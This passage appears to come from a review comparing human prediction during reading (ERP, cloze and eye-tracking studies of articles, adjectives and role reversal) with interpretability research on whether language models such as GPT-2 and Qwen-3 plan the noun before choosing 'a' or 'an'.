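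The researchers then looked for signs that readers had begun to predict a different noun. They asked new participants to complete the stories after the surprising article. Most of the replacement nouns remained unlikely, with an average cloze probability of 7%, but a few rose as high as 84%. In the brain recordings, nouns that the article had made more predictable produced a smaller N400, even after the researchers controlled for plausibility, similarity to the original noun, length and frequency. Fleur and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and they say it needs confirmation.

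An article can therefore change what the reader expects as well as test it, which affects how early we can date the prediction. If readers respond to the article because they expected *de*, they had formed a prediction before the article appeared. A response that comes from revising the expected noun shows only that they had a noun in mind before the noun appeared, and they might have thought of it while reading the article.

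### One prediction or several

DeLong and colleagues described prediction as graded because the response at the article changed smoothly with cloze probability. But as the reviewers of Nieuwland and colleagues' paper noted, all-or-nothing predictions can also produce a smooth curve when researchers average over many people and sentences. The curve therefore does not show that any single reader makes graded predictions. If "kite" has a cloze probability of 0.6, every reader might activate it to a moderate degree, or 60% of readers might expect it firmly and the rest not at all.

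It is also unclear whether a reader can expect "kite" and "airplane" at once. Some evidence comes from timed cloze tests. Staub and colleagues (2015) found that people gave even unlikely completions faster when the sentence had one very likely completion. If each person had thought only of the word they gave, the strength of another word should have made no difference. The researchers explain the result as a race in which several words become active together and the person says the first to reach a threshold. An unlikely word can get there before a very likely one only if it is unusually quick, so the unlikely answers people give are fast.

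A timed cloze test asks people to guess, which may make them predict more than they otherwise would. Haeuser and Borovsky (2025), in *Got it right up front?*, looked for signs that people predict more than one possible completion during ordinary reading. Native German speakers read sentences at their own pace, with articles whose gender did or did not match the most likely noun. The researchers measured how strongly each sentence favoured its most likely completion over the second most likely. In a sentence from an earlier study by the same laboratory, for example, a woman who is afraid of spiders dislikes going down into "the basement", which is masculine in German, or "the bedroom", which is neuter.

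People read the article faster when one completion was clearly the most likely and more slowly when two were about equally likely, whether or not the article fitted the most likely completion. Haeuser and Borovsky conclude that readers hold several predictions at once and weight them by likelihood.

Cloze probabilities come from groups, so two completions with similar probabilities could also mean that half the readers expect one noun and half the other. But a reader with a single firm guess should slow down only when the article contradicts it. An article that does not fit the favourite noun would contradict at least as many readers' guesses in a one-sided sentence, where almost everyone expects that noun, as in a balanced one. Single guesses therefore do not explain why people also read these articles more slowly in balanced sentences than in one-sided ones. General uncertainty might explain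 it, even if readers have no specific pair of nouns in mind.

A strong competitor does not always make a word harder to process. Haeuser and Borovsky describe a 2023 study by Brothers and colleagues in which the N400 at a noun depended on the noun's cloze probability but not on whether it had a strong competitor. When the two candidates were related in meaning, the N400 to both was smaller. The study measured responses to the noun itself, which may partly reflect integration.

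### Looking at the cake

Researchers can also measure expectations early by tracking eye movements. In the visual-world method, people listen to a sentence while looking at a picture, and a camera records where they look. Wong and colleagues describe an experiment by Altmann and Kamide (1999) as one of the method's most influential demonstrations. People saw a boy, a cake and several other objects, and heard either "The boy will eat the cake" or "The boy will move the cake". The cake was the only edible thing in the picture. After "eat", people looked at the cake before they heard the word "cake", and sooner than they did after "move".

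This avoids having to interpret a small voltage change, and other experiments have repeatedly found the same pattern. Listeners also use grammatical gender as a cue. Haeuser and Borovsky cite a 2016 experiment by Huettig and Janse in which Dutch listeners looked at the right object as soon as the article singled it out, before they heard its name.

The picture is also the method's main weakness, because it reduces thousands of possible nouns to a handful. A listener who hears "eat" can find the edible object without thinking of the word "cake". Nieuwland and colleagues point out that seeing the cake may also bring the word to mind before the sentence begins, so that "eat" only reactivates it. DeLong and colleagues' readers had no picture and had to retrieve "kite" from memory. The equivalent for a language model would be a prompt that lists the possible endings. Preparing the right one early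 would show that the model can choose from a list, which is easier than coming up with the ending itself.

### Small effects, fixed plans and particular sentences

The confidence intervals from the nine laboratories may help explain the 2005 result. With 334 readers, the margin of error at the article was about plus or minus 0.37 microvolts. If that margin shrinks with the square root of the number of readers, it would be about 1.2 microvolts in an experiment with 32. The result would then be statistically significant only if the estimated effect were at least 1.2 microvolts, about four times the 0.29 found in the larger study. The original estimate was roughly 1.25. This calculation ignores differences between sentences, and DeLong and colleagues used another kind of analysis, but it shows how a small experiment can produce a greatly exaggerated estimate even when the researchers do nothing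 improper.

Pre-registration stops researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the best result, but it can also commit them to a poor one. Nieuwland and colleagues averaged the voltage from 200 to 500 milliseconds over six electrodes, as the 2005 paper suggested. Urbach and colleagues found that the article effect in their data started only at about 300 milliseconds and lay further back on the head, so averaging from 200 milliseconds made the effect about a third smaller.

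Fleur and colleagues used one experiment to search for an effect and another to test it. In the first data set, they looked at every electrode and time point for a sign that readers had expected the article itself. The most promising results were at the back of the head, though none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. They then preregistered that area and time window, recruited 80 new readers and found an effect of 0.73 microvolts, compared with 0.69 in the first experiment.

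The choice of sentences can matter as much as the number of readers. Fleur and colleagues point out that earlier Dutch experiments presented "the" in places where many readers expected "a". In one set of materials, 45% of people's completions contained "a". Readers in these experiments may have been responding to the unexpected "the" as well as to its gender. Urbach and colleagues saw the article effect most clearly in experiments with 160 and 240 sentences, rather than the original 80. They also tried to let the size of the effect vary from sentence to sentence, but the regressions often failed to reach a stable solution. Their final models assume the same effect in every sentence, so it is unclear whether the effect occurs in most sentences or only some.

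A language model gives essentially the same probabilities each time it reads the same sentence, so the sample consists only of the sentences, with no equivalent of the 334 readers to average over. A model's response to "an" in one sentence about kites could come from something peculiar to kites, and only a large and varied set of sentences can rule that out.

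## The a/an test applied to language models

Researchers who run the a/an test on people have to infer readers' expectations from voltage differences of a fraction of a microvolt, and they still dispute whether readers respond to the article at all. With a language model, they can stop the text before the article and read off the exact probability of "an", but this doesn't show whether the model already represents a particular upcoming noun.

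### Why the right article proves little

Take the opening "Someone who handles financial records is", which Hanna and Ameisen used in their experiments. Suppose that in the text a model learned from, such openings continue with "an accountant" 50% of the time, "an auditor" 10% and "a bookkeeper" 40%. A well-trained model should give "an" the summed probability of all the continuations that begin with it:

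p(an) = p(an accountant) + p(an auditor) = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6

A model could give "an" a probability of 0.6 by representing the three nouns, assigning each a probability, and adding up the probabilities of those that start with a vowel. It could also have learned that "an" follows openings of this kind about 60% of the time, and represent no noun until after the article. Training rewards both methods equally because it scores the prediction of the article separately from that of the noun. Yan, Kuperberg and Jaeger (2017), in *Prediction (or not) during language processing*, raise the same possibility for people, who might expect a particular article directly from the context, without going through the meaning of the noun.

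The model's nouns don't reveal its method either. Once it has written "an", "bookkeeper" no longer fits, and the probability of "accountant" rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. A model that writes "an" 60% of the time and follows it with "accountant" 83% of the time produces "an accountant" in half of its sentences. A model that picks the noun first and then the matching article also produces it in half, so counting sentences can't distinguish the two models, however many they write.

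By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. People sometimes use this rule to counter the claim that a system trained to predict one token at a time cannot plan. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) accepts that a large enough next-token predictor could match any distribution of text, including text that people planned carefully. But the rule only shows what such a model can express, not whether training it to predict the next token teaches it to plan.

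To tell the two methods apart, researchers have to change something inside the model. If they could delete "accountant" from the first model, "auditor" at 0.1 and "bookkeeper" at 0.4 would remain, and the probability of "an" should fall from 0.6 to 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A model that goes straight from the context to the article has no "accountant" to delete at that point, so "an" should stay at 0.6. The calculation assumes that a model can hold several candidate nouns at once. *Internal Planning in Language Models* offers some support for this assumption, since the models it studied kept information about correct continuations that they did not use.

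### A neuron for "an"

*We found an neuron in GPT-2* describes an early attempt to locate the choice between "a" and "an" inside a model. The prompt first mentioned picking a pear from a pear tree and then continued "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64%. When the researchers changed "apple" to "lemon", the model preferred "a".

They then used activation patching, copying parts of the model's activity from the apple run into the lemon run to see which parts brought "an" back. A single neuron, one of the many thousands of numbers the model computes at each position, restored half the difference between the two runs. Its output points in nearly the same direction as the model's vector for "an", and it is most active just before "an" appears.

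The researchers found a part of the model that produces "an", but they say they still can't fully explain how the model determines when to use it. Their prompt also names the apple tree, so the model might have been preparing to repeat a word that had just appeared.

In a collection of about 10 million tokens, "an" occurred 12,000 times but was GPT-2 Large's top prediction only 1,500 times. The researchers suggest that smaller models default to the more frequent "a". Even a perfect model would show part of this gap, because its top prediction would be "a" wherever "a" has a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4.

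### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen's definition of a plan consists of two conditions. After the model has read n tokens, a single internal representation must satisfy both:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to output a specific token or concept at position n + k, where k is greater than 1. At least one other token therefore comes first.
- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write a context that licenses that token or concept, meaning words that make it fit.

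Their example of the difference is a model that is given "The capital of Texas" and continues with "is Austin". If the model already represents Austin when it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation stops it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, that is forward planning. But the model would probably have written "is" after any state's name, so Austin did not shape the words that lead up to it. In the financial-records sentence, a representation of "accountant" has to make the model write both "an" and "accountant".

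*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar pair of criteria. It classifies a feature as improvisation if the feature encodes a later word but affects the output only at the position just before that word. It also has a category for ambiguous cases, such as when the later word already appears in the prompt. The GPT-2 apple tree example would fall into this ambiguous category.

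### Accountants, dogs and octopuses

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, on three tasks in which a function word must agree with a word the model has not yet written. The models answered without writing out any reasoning first.

In the a/an task, the model completes descriptions of professions and everyday objects. Each prompt begins with one completed example to show that an article should come next. The is/are task uses subtraction problems. If there were 5 dogs and 4 went away, the model should continue "Now there" with "is 1". If more than one dog remained, it should continue with "are". The el/la task is in Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender. For example, the model should complete "The sea animal with eight tentacles is" with *el pulpo* ("the octopus").

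Of the 458 a/an items, 353 take "a" and 105 take "an". A program that always answered "a" would score 77%, and one that also got half of the "an" items right would score 89%. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report recall for each form, which is the share of items requiring that form that the model gets right. Always answering "a" gives a recall of 1 for "a" and 0 for "an".

A similar baseline applies to the dogs. The numbers run from 1 to 9, which allows 36 subtractions with a positive answer, and only 8 of them leave a single animal. If each subtraction appears equally often, always answering "are" would score 78%.

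| Task | Items | Score for always giving the commoner form | Recall of the rarer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | 458 | 77% | "an": zero in the two smallest models, above 0.8 at 14 billion parameters |
| is/are | 360 | about 78% | "is": poor below 8 billion parameters, perfect from 8 billion |
| el/la | 411 | 54% | "la": rises with size but never above 0.6 |

The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Recall of "an" then rose smoothly through the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

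The difficulty of the descriptions does not explain why the small models failed. When given the correct article, models above 4 billion parameters produced the expected noun more than 80% of the time, and the smaller ones were moderately accurate. This comparison is a little generous because the article is itself a clue to the noun. The subtraction task is more convincing because small models wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog", getting the number right even after a plural verb. They lacked a way to let the coming number affect the verb.

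### Removing and boosting "accountant"

To find out how the larger models choose the article, Hanna and Ameisen traced how active sparse features raise or lower one another's activation between the prompt and the output. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were already active at "is", before the model had written any article. These features strengthened others that promote "an".

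Such a map may leave out or misdescribe part of the computation, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the planning features. For each item, they counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the expected noun or had that noun in at least half of the ten texts that activated it most. They then set these features' activations to zero on items where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five on items where it had chosen the wrong one.

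Removing the noun's features made the correct article less likely on "an" items, and boosting them made it much more likely. This is expected if the noun contributes to the choice of article. If the model relied only on a link from the context to "an", removing the features for "accountant" should not have changed the probability of "an".

The first test used only cases where the models succeeded and the second only cases where they failed, so a random disturbance could also have moved the results in the expected directions. To check, Hanna and Ameisen intervened on the same number of randomly chosen active features. Removing random features occasionally hurt performance, but multiplying their activations by five did not help the models choose the right article.

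Neither intervention had much effect on items that take "a". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the planning features matter mostly when the model has to overcome its tendency to write "a". The evidence for planning therefore comes from the 105 "an" items. On the 353 "a" items, the model may write "a" by default, whether or not it has planned a noun. The experiments on people avoided this problem by balancing the two articles.

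The interventions also worked on the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which got many "an" items wrong. These models had far fewer active planning features when they failed than when they succeeded. The two smallest models rarely had any active, and the 14-billion-parameter model had many whether it failed or succeeded. The mid-sized models seem to have the link from noun to article but often fail to activate the noun strongly enough.

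The is/are task gave similar results. Features for the number 1 were common and promoted "is", and the interventions changed the verb on items that needed it. But "is" always goes with 1 in this task, so the model needs to learn only one link. To choose "an" correctly, it has to connect the article to more than a hundred different nouns.

Spanish was the least successful case. The models had few features for the expected noun, and changing them barely affected the choice of article. These features often responded to the English word, which has no gender. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish than in English and Chinese. That is unfortunate, because a test based on gender would have avoided the problem of "an old kite".

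In Chinese, a noun after a number needs a measure word, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread", and the right word depends on the noun. The researchers wrote ten sentences, such as one about a bird singing in a cage, and replaced the planning features for one noun with those for another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the most successful one. Because the test involved ten different measure words, a general preference for one of them could not produce this result. However, ten sentences is a small sample, and the researchers say their knowledge of Chinese is limited.

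### The sound of the next word

A model learns almost entirely from text, which doesn't mark how "hour" or "university" sounds. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) asked whether models memorise the article for each word or apply something more like a rule. They studied three small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, each with one to three billion parameters.

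Kim and Lee began with the vector that a model assigns to each token before any other processing. They trained a simple classifier on the vectors of thousands of ordinary words, such as "apple" and "banana", to tell words that take "an" from words that take "a". They then tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "unique", where the first letter suggests the wrong article. It classified 41 of 41 exceptions correctly in one model, 39 of 41 in another and 49 of 50 in the third. The classifier relies on a single direction in the vector space. When they removed that direction and trained a new classifier on what was left, the new classifier did no better than chance.

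They call this a phonological direction, meaning one that encodes sound, but they labelled words by the article that usually precedes them in Wikipedia, not by pronunciation. "Takes 'an'" may be a more accurate description. When they asked the models directly whether a word began with a vowel sound, moving the word along the direction affected the answers only weakly and inconsistently.

Next, Kim and Lee borrowed an idea from Jean Berko, who showed in 1958 that English speakers can form the plural of a made-up word such as "wug". They invented 500 tokens by sampling vectors that resemble those of real words, and adjusted only each one's position along the direction. They placed each token in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ..." and had the model translate it into English. Chinese has no equivalent of the choice between "a" and "an", so the sentence gave no hint of which to use. The model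 almost always used "a" for tokens at one end of the direction and mostly used "an" for tokens at the other end.

No model had seen these tokens in training, so none could have memorised which article goes with them. It is therefore hard to argue that models choose articles only through learned links between particular contexts and "an". However, the invented word was already in the prompt, so the experiment shows only that a model can fit an article to a word it has been given, not that it produces the word on its own.

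Kim and Lee used ordinary Wikipedia text. They fitted a linear map from the hidden state where the model predicts the article to the hidden state one position later, where it predicts the next word. If the first state already contains the next word, the map should recover it. In the late layers, the actual next word was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time. A model with 70 billion parameters reached 82%, compared with 45% for the words that follow randomly chosen tokens. The method also handles phrases like "an old kite", because it tests for whatever word follows the article, including adjectives.

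Kim and Lee kept only the places where the model's top predictions matched both the article and the word after it, so these figures do not describe articles in general. This excluded sentences like the one about financial records whenever the model favoured "accountant" and the writer had chosen "bookkeeper". In the places they kept, the context often determines the next word almost completely. The random tokens passed the same filter, so predictability alone may not explain the gap between 82% and 45%. But an article adds little to what the context already suggests about the next word, while a random word can greatly change what is likely to follow. This difference would also make words after articles easier to forecast.

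Finally, they tested whether the forecast affects the choice of article. They used the map in reverse to find which direction in the earlier hidden state corresponds to "takes 'an'" in the forecast word. They then moved the state along that direction, towards the average for the other article. In the three small models, this flipped 84% to 90% of choices at the most effective layer. It flipped 86% in the 70-billion-parameter model, 75% in a French model choosing between *l'* and *le* or *la*, and 66% in an Italian model choosing between *un* and *uno*.

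Kim and Lee conclude that the model predicts the word after the article and uses that word's sound to choose the article. The steering result also has a simpler explanation. By the late layers, the hidden state presumably contains the article the model is about to write. A map trained to predict the word after the article would learn to use that information, since "an" rules out every word that begins with a consonant sound. The direction found by running the map in reverse could then partly be a direction for writing "an", much like the neuron in GPT-2. Pushing along it would change the article whether or not the model had used a prediction of the following word to choose it.

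In the 70-billion-parameter model, the forecast appeared at earlier layers than the steering effect. The model may therefore have identified the noun before choosing the article, though the order alone does not show that one caused the other. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their method does not identify the exact computations involved. Hanna and Ameisen provide better evidence on this point because they changed features for a particular noun and observed the effect on the article. Kim and Lee show that the link from word to article extends to words the model has never seen, and they find a similar pattern in several families of models.

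### Is one word ahead a plan?

One objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like the name "New York". Choosing "an" would then be the first step in producing that unit and would involve no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", and that "is 1" is much less likely to be a single unit.

The reply helps, though "there is 1" is also a common sequence that a model could have stored. The invented tokens are perhaps a better answer, because the model chose the right article for words that did not exist when it was trained, so it cannot have stored them with "an". Those words were in the prompt, however, so only the two experiments together answer the objection. One shows that nouns the model has not yet written affect the article, and the other shows that a noun can affect the article without a stored phrase.

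The "accountant" feature might also raise the probability of "an" by accident. A model scores each possible next token by comparing its hidden state with a vector for that token, so if the feature pushed the hidden state towards the vector for "an", boosting it would make "an" more likely even if the model had no mechanism for matching articles to nouns. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed, which left only their direct influence on the output. The effects became much weaker, and boosting did harm as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

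The researchers also boosted the same noun features while models continued simple children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it, so the features seem to affect the choice of article mainly where the sentence already calls for one. In Chinese, the direct influence was larger, at about half the full effect. Hanna and Ameisen think this is because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

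The short distance is a harder objection to answer. The noun is the second upcoming token, and k = 2 is the smallest value the definition allows. The test also can't be extended to longer distances in English, because an adjective before the noun would determine the article. A model that had planned "accountant" but was going to write "a careful accountant" should choose "a", which the test would count as a failure to plan. Gender agreement could test planning over longer distances, but Qwen-3 did worst on that task.

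Hanna and Ameisen describe what they found as simple planning. They think models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, rather than acquiring a general ability, and start with the tasks that are common in training and matter most for predicting text. The same models showed little backward planning when they completed rhyming couplets, where the goal is several words away. Success with "an" is therefore weak evidence that a model could prepare for the end of a sentence or a story.

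In the 14-billion-parameter model, a representation of the noun was active one word early, and removing it changed the article the model wrote before the noun. This rules out the strongest form of the view that language models don't plan ahead, in which a model never represents a word before the step that produces it.

### Choosing an article and being handed one

The readers in DeLong and colleagues' study reacted to an article that someone else had picked. Experimenters can also supply the article to a language model and measure how it changes the model's predictions about the noun. Letting the model generate the article instead can show whether the upcoming noun affects it.

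Yan and colleagues work out how much a reader ought to adjust. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each noun is

p(noun | article) = p(article | noun) × p(noun) / p(article)

where all the probabilities also depend on the earlier context. The bottom of the fraction is the summed probability from the start of this section. If the financial-records sentence continues with "a", the probability of "bookkeeper" jumps from 0.4 to 1, and the other two nouns drop to zero. Yan and colleagues measure such a shift with Bayesian surprise, which averages the logarithm of new probability divided by old over all the nouns, weighted by their new probabilities. Here it is log₂(1/0.4), or 1.32 bits, after "a" and log₂(1/0.6), or 0.74 bits, after "an".

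Those figures are also the surprisals of the two articles. The match is exact here because each noun allows only one article, and Yan and colleagues argue that the match is also close in the human experiments. An article's surprisal can therefore be used to estimate how much the article should change a reader's expectations about the noun. But the surprisal does not show that a language model had expectations about the noun before the article, because a model that links contexts directly to articles would produce the same surprisal.

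When Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models the wrong article, the best ones still wrote the expected noun 30% to 40% of the time, producing phrases like "a accountant". Since a model could write almost any noun there, the rate expected by chance would be close to zero. The researchers suggest that the plan for the noun is sometimes strong enough to override the grammar.

The results from the dogs example cast doubt on that interpretation. Given the wrong verb, the smaller models almost always wrote the correct number anyway, while the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters often changed the number to suit the verb. After a wrong "is", they tended to write 1 whatever the subtraction required. The smallest models were the most likely to keep the original number, yet they could not choose "is" when the answer was 1, so keeping the original word seems a poor sign of planning. They may have worked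 out the number only after the verb and ignored the mismatch. A larger model that changes its answer may have dropped a plan or never had one, and its output would be the same either way.

Language models are usually trained by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of an existing text and then continues from the token the writer used, even if its own prediction was wrong. A model that would have written "a" before "accountant" is therefore given the correct "an" before it predicts the noun. Hanna and Ameisen, drawing on *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, suggest that this reduces the pressure to plan. They expect more pressure in reinforcement learning on text the model has written itself, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

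Hanna and Ameisen's comparison of Qwen-3 with its base versions, which lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant, is inconclusive. The base versions with at least 1.7 billion parameters recalled "an" slightly more often than the finished models. On the subtraction task, only the finished models learned to choose "is" reliably, although the base versions could do the arithmetic. They attribute both differences to practice, since descriptions of professions resemble ordinary text and the later training emphasised mathematics.

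## Separating the message from word association

Tests with articles and adjectives can show that people expected a noun before it appeared, but not why they expected it. Suppose a story introduces very religious grandparents and continues "Above the head of their bed hangs a". Most Dutch readers complete it with "cross". They may have worked out what such a couple would hang on the wall, but the word "religious" also reminds people of crosses, and "religious" and "grandparents" together may do so more strongly. Psychologists call this effect priming. If priming explains the expectation, readers would think of "cross" whatever the sentence meant.

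Association can affect the brain's response even when a sentence makes no sense. *Reading Words in Discourse* (Ledoux, Camblin and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment by Cyma Van Petten that used nonsense sentences such as "When the moon is rusted it is available to buy many stars". The N400 to "stars" was smaller because "moon" came before it. In a later experiment with strongly predictive sentences, related pairs such as "life" and "death" did not affect the N400. Because association matters only in some contexts, researchers have to test for it each time.

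### Stories with the same words and another message

Otten, Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2007), in *Great expectations*, wrote two versions of 160 short Dutch stories. The predictive version made one noun likely, while the prime control kept the suggestive words but changed the message so that it no longer predicted that noun. In the story about the cross, the grandparents became "not very religious". In other stories, the control changed the word order, or added or replaced words that were not suggestive. When 66 people completed the stories, the predicted noun had an average cloze probability of 0.74 in the predictive versions and 0.18 in the controls.

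As in the earlier story about the safe, listeners then heard an adjective. Its ending either matched the gender of the favoured noun, "cross" (*groot*), or did not (*grote*, which fits "crucifix"). At least three words separated the adjective from the noun. If the word "religious" alone had brought "cross" to mind, *grote* should have been equally surprising in both versions.

In the 29 listeners with usable recordings, adjectives of the wrong gender produced a more negative voltage at the right front of the head from 300 to 600 milliseconds, but only in the predictive stories. The researchers also tested whether the effect differed between the two versions, and it did (p = 0.02). Without that test, a significant effect in only one version would have been weak evidence of a difference.

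The controls still left some expectation, since the favoured noun was six times as likely as the alternative, which had a cloze probability of 0.03. Otten and colleagues also did not deliberately include strong primes, so they could not rule out that strongly associated words create expectations by themselves.

Otten and Van Berkum (2008), in *Discourse-Based Word Anticipation During Language Processing*, repeated the test with 24 people who read the stories. In one story, a brave knight sees a dragon threatening a benevolent sorcerer and quickly reaches for a weapon, most likely a sword. In the control version, the sorcerer sees the dragon threatening the knight, so the sorcerer is the one who reaches for something. The effect of the adjective again differed between the two versions (p = 0.001), but it appeared from 900 to 1,100 milliseconds. These two studies are among the Dutch follow-ups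 that found effects at different times, but both found that the message matters.

The same readers also saw 80 stories in which an absurd word replaced the likely one. In one, two friends who feel like dancing and flirting go to "a stove" instead of the expected "a disco". In the control version, the friends have already danced and no longer feel like flirting. Raters found "stove" about equally absurd in both versions, at 1.60 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 7, but it produced a more positive voltage in the predictive stories, starting after about 300 milliseconds. Since "stove" fits neither version, this difference probably did not come from how easily readers could integrate the word. A reviewer suggested that readers of the more informative story might have tried harder to make sense of "stove", perhaps as teenage slang for a disco. Otten and Van Berkum doubted this but could not rule it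 out.

In this experiment's controls, the likely word still had an average cloze probability of 0.35. People who found a story hard to finish apparently often chose the word that suited its vocabulary, even when it did not suit the message. Cloze probabilities can therefore partly reflect word association.

### What a change of order can rule out

Researchers can also keep the words and rearrange them. Ledoux and colleagues describe an experiment by Robin Morris that compared "The gardener talked as the barber trimmed the mustache" with "The gardener talked to the barber and trimmed the mustache". "Barber" and "trimmed" precede "mustache" in both, but the barber does the trimming only in the first sentence. Readers processed "mustache" more easily only in that sentence. An effect that depends on the arrangement cannot come from the separate words alone. However, an earlier experiment with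 a similar change found that the words were enough to produce the effect. Scrambling a sentence completely is a cruder test because it destroys the grammar along with the message.

Swapping roles keeps the words and the type of sentence the same and changes only who does what to whom. For example, "which customer the waitress served" becomes "which waitress the customer served". Both versions bring a restaurant to mind, so the swap also controls for the general scene. If "served" is as easy to process in the second version as in the first, the roles of waitress and customer have not yet affected the response.

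In backward association, "backward" describes the direction of the link between two words, whatever their order in the sentence. People who hear "stork" often think of "baby", but people who hear "baby" rarely think of "stork". If "stork" is still easier to process after "baby", the benefit probably arose after "stork" appeared. Ledoux and colleagues describe one possible mechanism, semantic matching, in which people notice that two words are related and use this to respond faster. Such word pairs can therefore test whether a benefit requires prediction, but they do not separate the effect of association from that of the sentence's message. Many similarity scores cannot identify these pairs because they give "baby" and "stork" the same value in either direction.

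For language models, backward association is a problem only if researchers measure at the target or later, because "stork" comes after "baby" and cannot change the hidden state there.

### Customers, waitresses and extra time

Wing-Yee Chow, Colin Phillips and colleagues used role reversal to study how people predict verbs. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) describes their main result. Readers' N400 to "served" was about the same whether the waitress served the customer or the customer served the waitress. The N400 changed when a different noun made the verb unlikely, as when "which illustrator the author had hired" became "which readers the author had hired". Readers responded quickly to who was in the sentence but not to who did what.

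In such experiments, people usually judge correctly afterwards that the reversed sentence is odd, so the readers had not simply misunderstood it. Chow and colleagues suspected that roles take longer to affect predictions, and tested this in Mandarin, where both nouns can come before the verb. In a sentence about a thief arresting a cop, "arrest" produced only a small N400 when it came immediately after the nouns. When the words "that evening" came before the verb, the N400 to the reversed sentence grew larger than the N400 to the normal one. "That evening" gives no information about who arrested whom, and it appeared in both versions, so the likely explanation is that readers had more time. On this account, association shapes the first prediction of the verb and the roles affect it later.

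Stone and Rabovsky (2025), in *The role of syntactic and semantic cues in preventing temporary illusions*, tried to repeat the finding with 74 readers of German. Their sentences described, for example, a moderator inviting a guest or the guest inviting the moderator. The verb either came immediately or followed a neutral word such as "additionally" or a suggestive phrase such as "to the panel show".

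| What came before the verb | Increase in the N400 when roles were reversed (microvolts) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.35 | −0.13 to 0.82 |
| Neutral delay | 0.53 | 0.05 to 1.00 |
| Suggestive delay | 0.43 | −0.05 to 0.93 |

Stone and Rabovsky tentatively conclude that the neutral delay helped readers notice the reversal. But the three estimates are close together, and directly comparing a neutral delay with no delay gave a difference of 0.17 microvolts, with an interval from −0.49 to 0.83. Their simulations suggested that even 200 readers would not have given a conclusive answer. The data do show an effect of roles across the three conditions combined. A Japanese experiment they cite, by Nakamura and colleagues (2024), provides better evidence that time matters. In that experiment, showing the words more slowly was enough to produce a larger N400.

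*Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* lists the common explanations for a missing N400 effect: readers may not use roles to predict the verb, they may use them too late, or the N400 may reflect associations between words instead of predictions from the whole sentence. If the last explanation is right, the N400 at "served" is weak evidence of what readers predicted.

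Extra time may also explain why swapping the knight and the sorcerer mattered. That swap came in the opening sentence, several words before the adjective, whereas "served" directly followed the two nouns. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so the closest equivalent to extra time is extra tokens between the nouns and the verb.

### Looking at the policeman

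Association may also explain some of the eye movements that researchers have taken as signs of prediction. When people hear "The boy will eat" and look at a cake, they may be predicting what the boy will eat, or they may look at it only because they associate "eat" with food.

To separate the two, Kukona, Fang and colleagues (2011), in *The time course of anticipatory constraint integration*, had 16 students look at pictures while listening to sentences about a character called Toby. In "Toby arrests the crook", the word "arrests" is closely associated with both crooks and policemen. But Toby is already doing the arresting, so a listener who follows the sentence should expect a crook rather than a policeman. After the verb and before "crook", the students looked at the crook only slightly more often than at the policeman, which suggests that both association and prediction influenced where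 they looked.

A second experiment used passive sentences, such as "Toby was arrested by the policeman", which gave listeners more time and more grammatical clues before the last noun. They favoured the correct picture more strongly, but still looked at the wrong one to some extent. Like the Mandarin results, this suggests that roles have more influence when people have more time, although the extra clues may also have helped.

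Kukona and colleagues reviewed an earlier experiment with a similar pattern. People who heard that a hare would eat something looked at a cabbage on 30% of trials and at a fox on 13%. When they heard that something would eat the hare, they looked at the fox on 27% and the cabbage on 20%. The experimenters did not compare these looks with looks at an unrelated object, such as the tree in the same picture, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the looking came from association.

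An experiment without the policeman would have overstated how well the students predicted. A test of planning could likewise overstate how well a language model plans if every word associated with the prompt is also a right answer.

### Role reversal and negation in language models

Allyson Ettinger (2020) gave psycholinguistic tests of this kind to BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. Lee and colleagues report that BERT responded to role reversals, though less well than people do. BERT failed more basically on Ettinger's negation test, where it still preferred "bird" to "tree" after "A robin is not a".

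Lee and colleagues tested BERT, the similar model RoBERTa and three sizes of GPT-2 on the restaurant sentences. They subtracted a verb's surprisal in the normal sentence from its surprisal in the reversed one:

surprisal effect = surprisal(served | reversed roles) − surprisal(served | normal roles)

A positive result means the model gave the verb a lower probability after the reversal. Swapping roles had a smaller effect than replacing a noun, and in the smallest GPT-2 it had none. That resembles the early response in people. But changing "The hearty meal was devoured" to "The hearty meal was devouring" had a very large effect on the models, though it barely affects the human N400. Lee and colleagues suspect the models relied on particular word forms rather than a general grasp of roles. *Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) also finds that, relative to human cloze answers, GPT-2 underestimates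 how surprising reversed sentences are.

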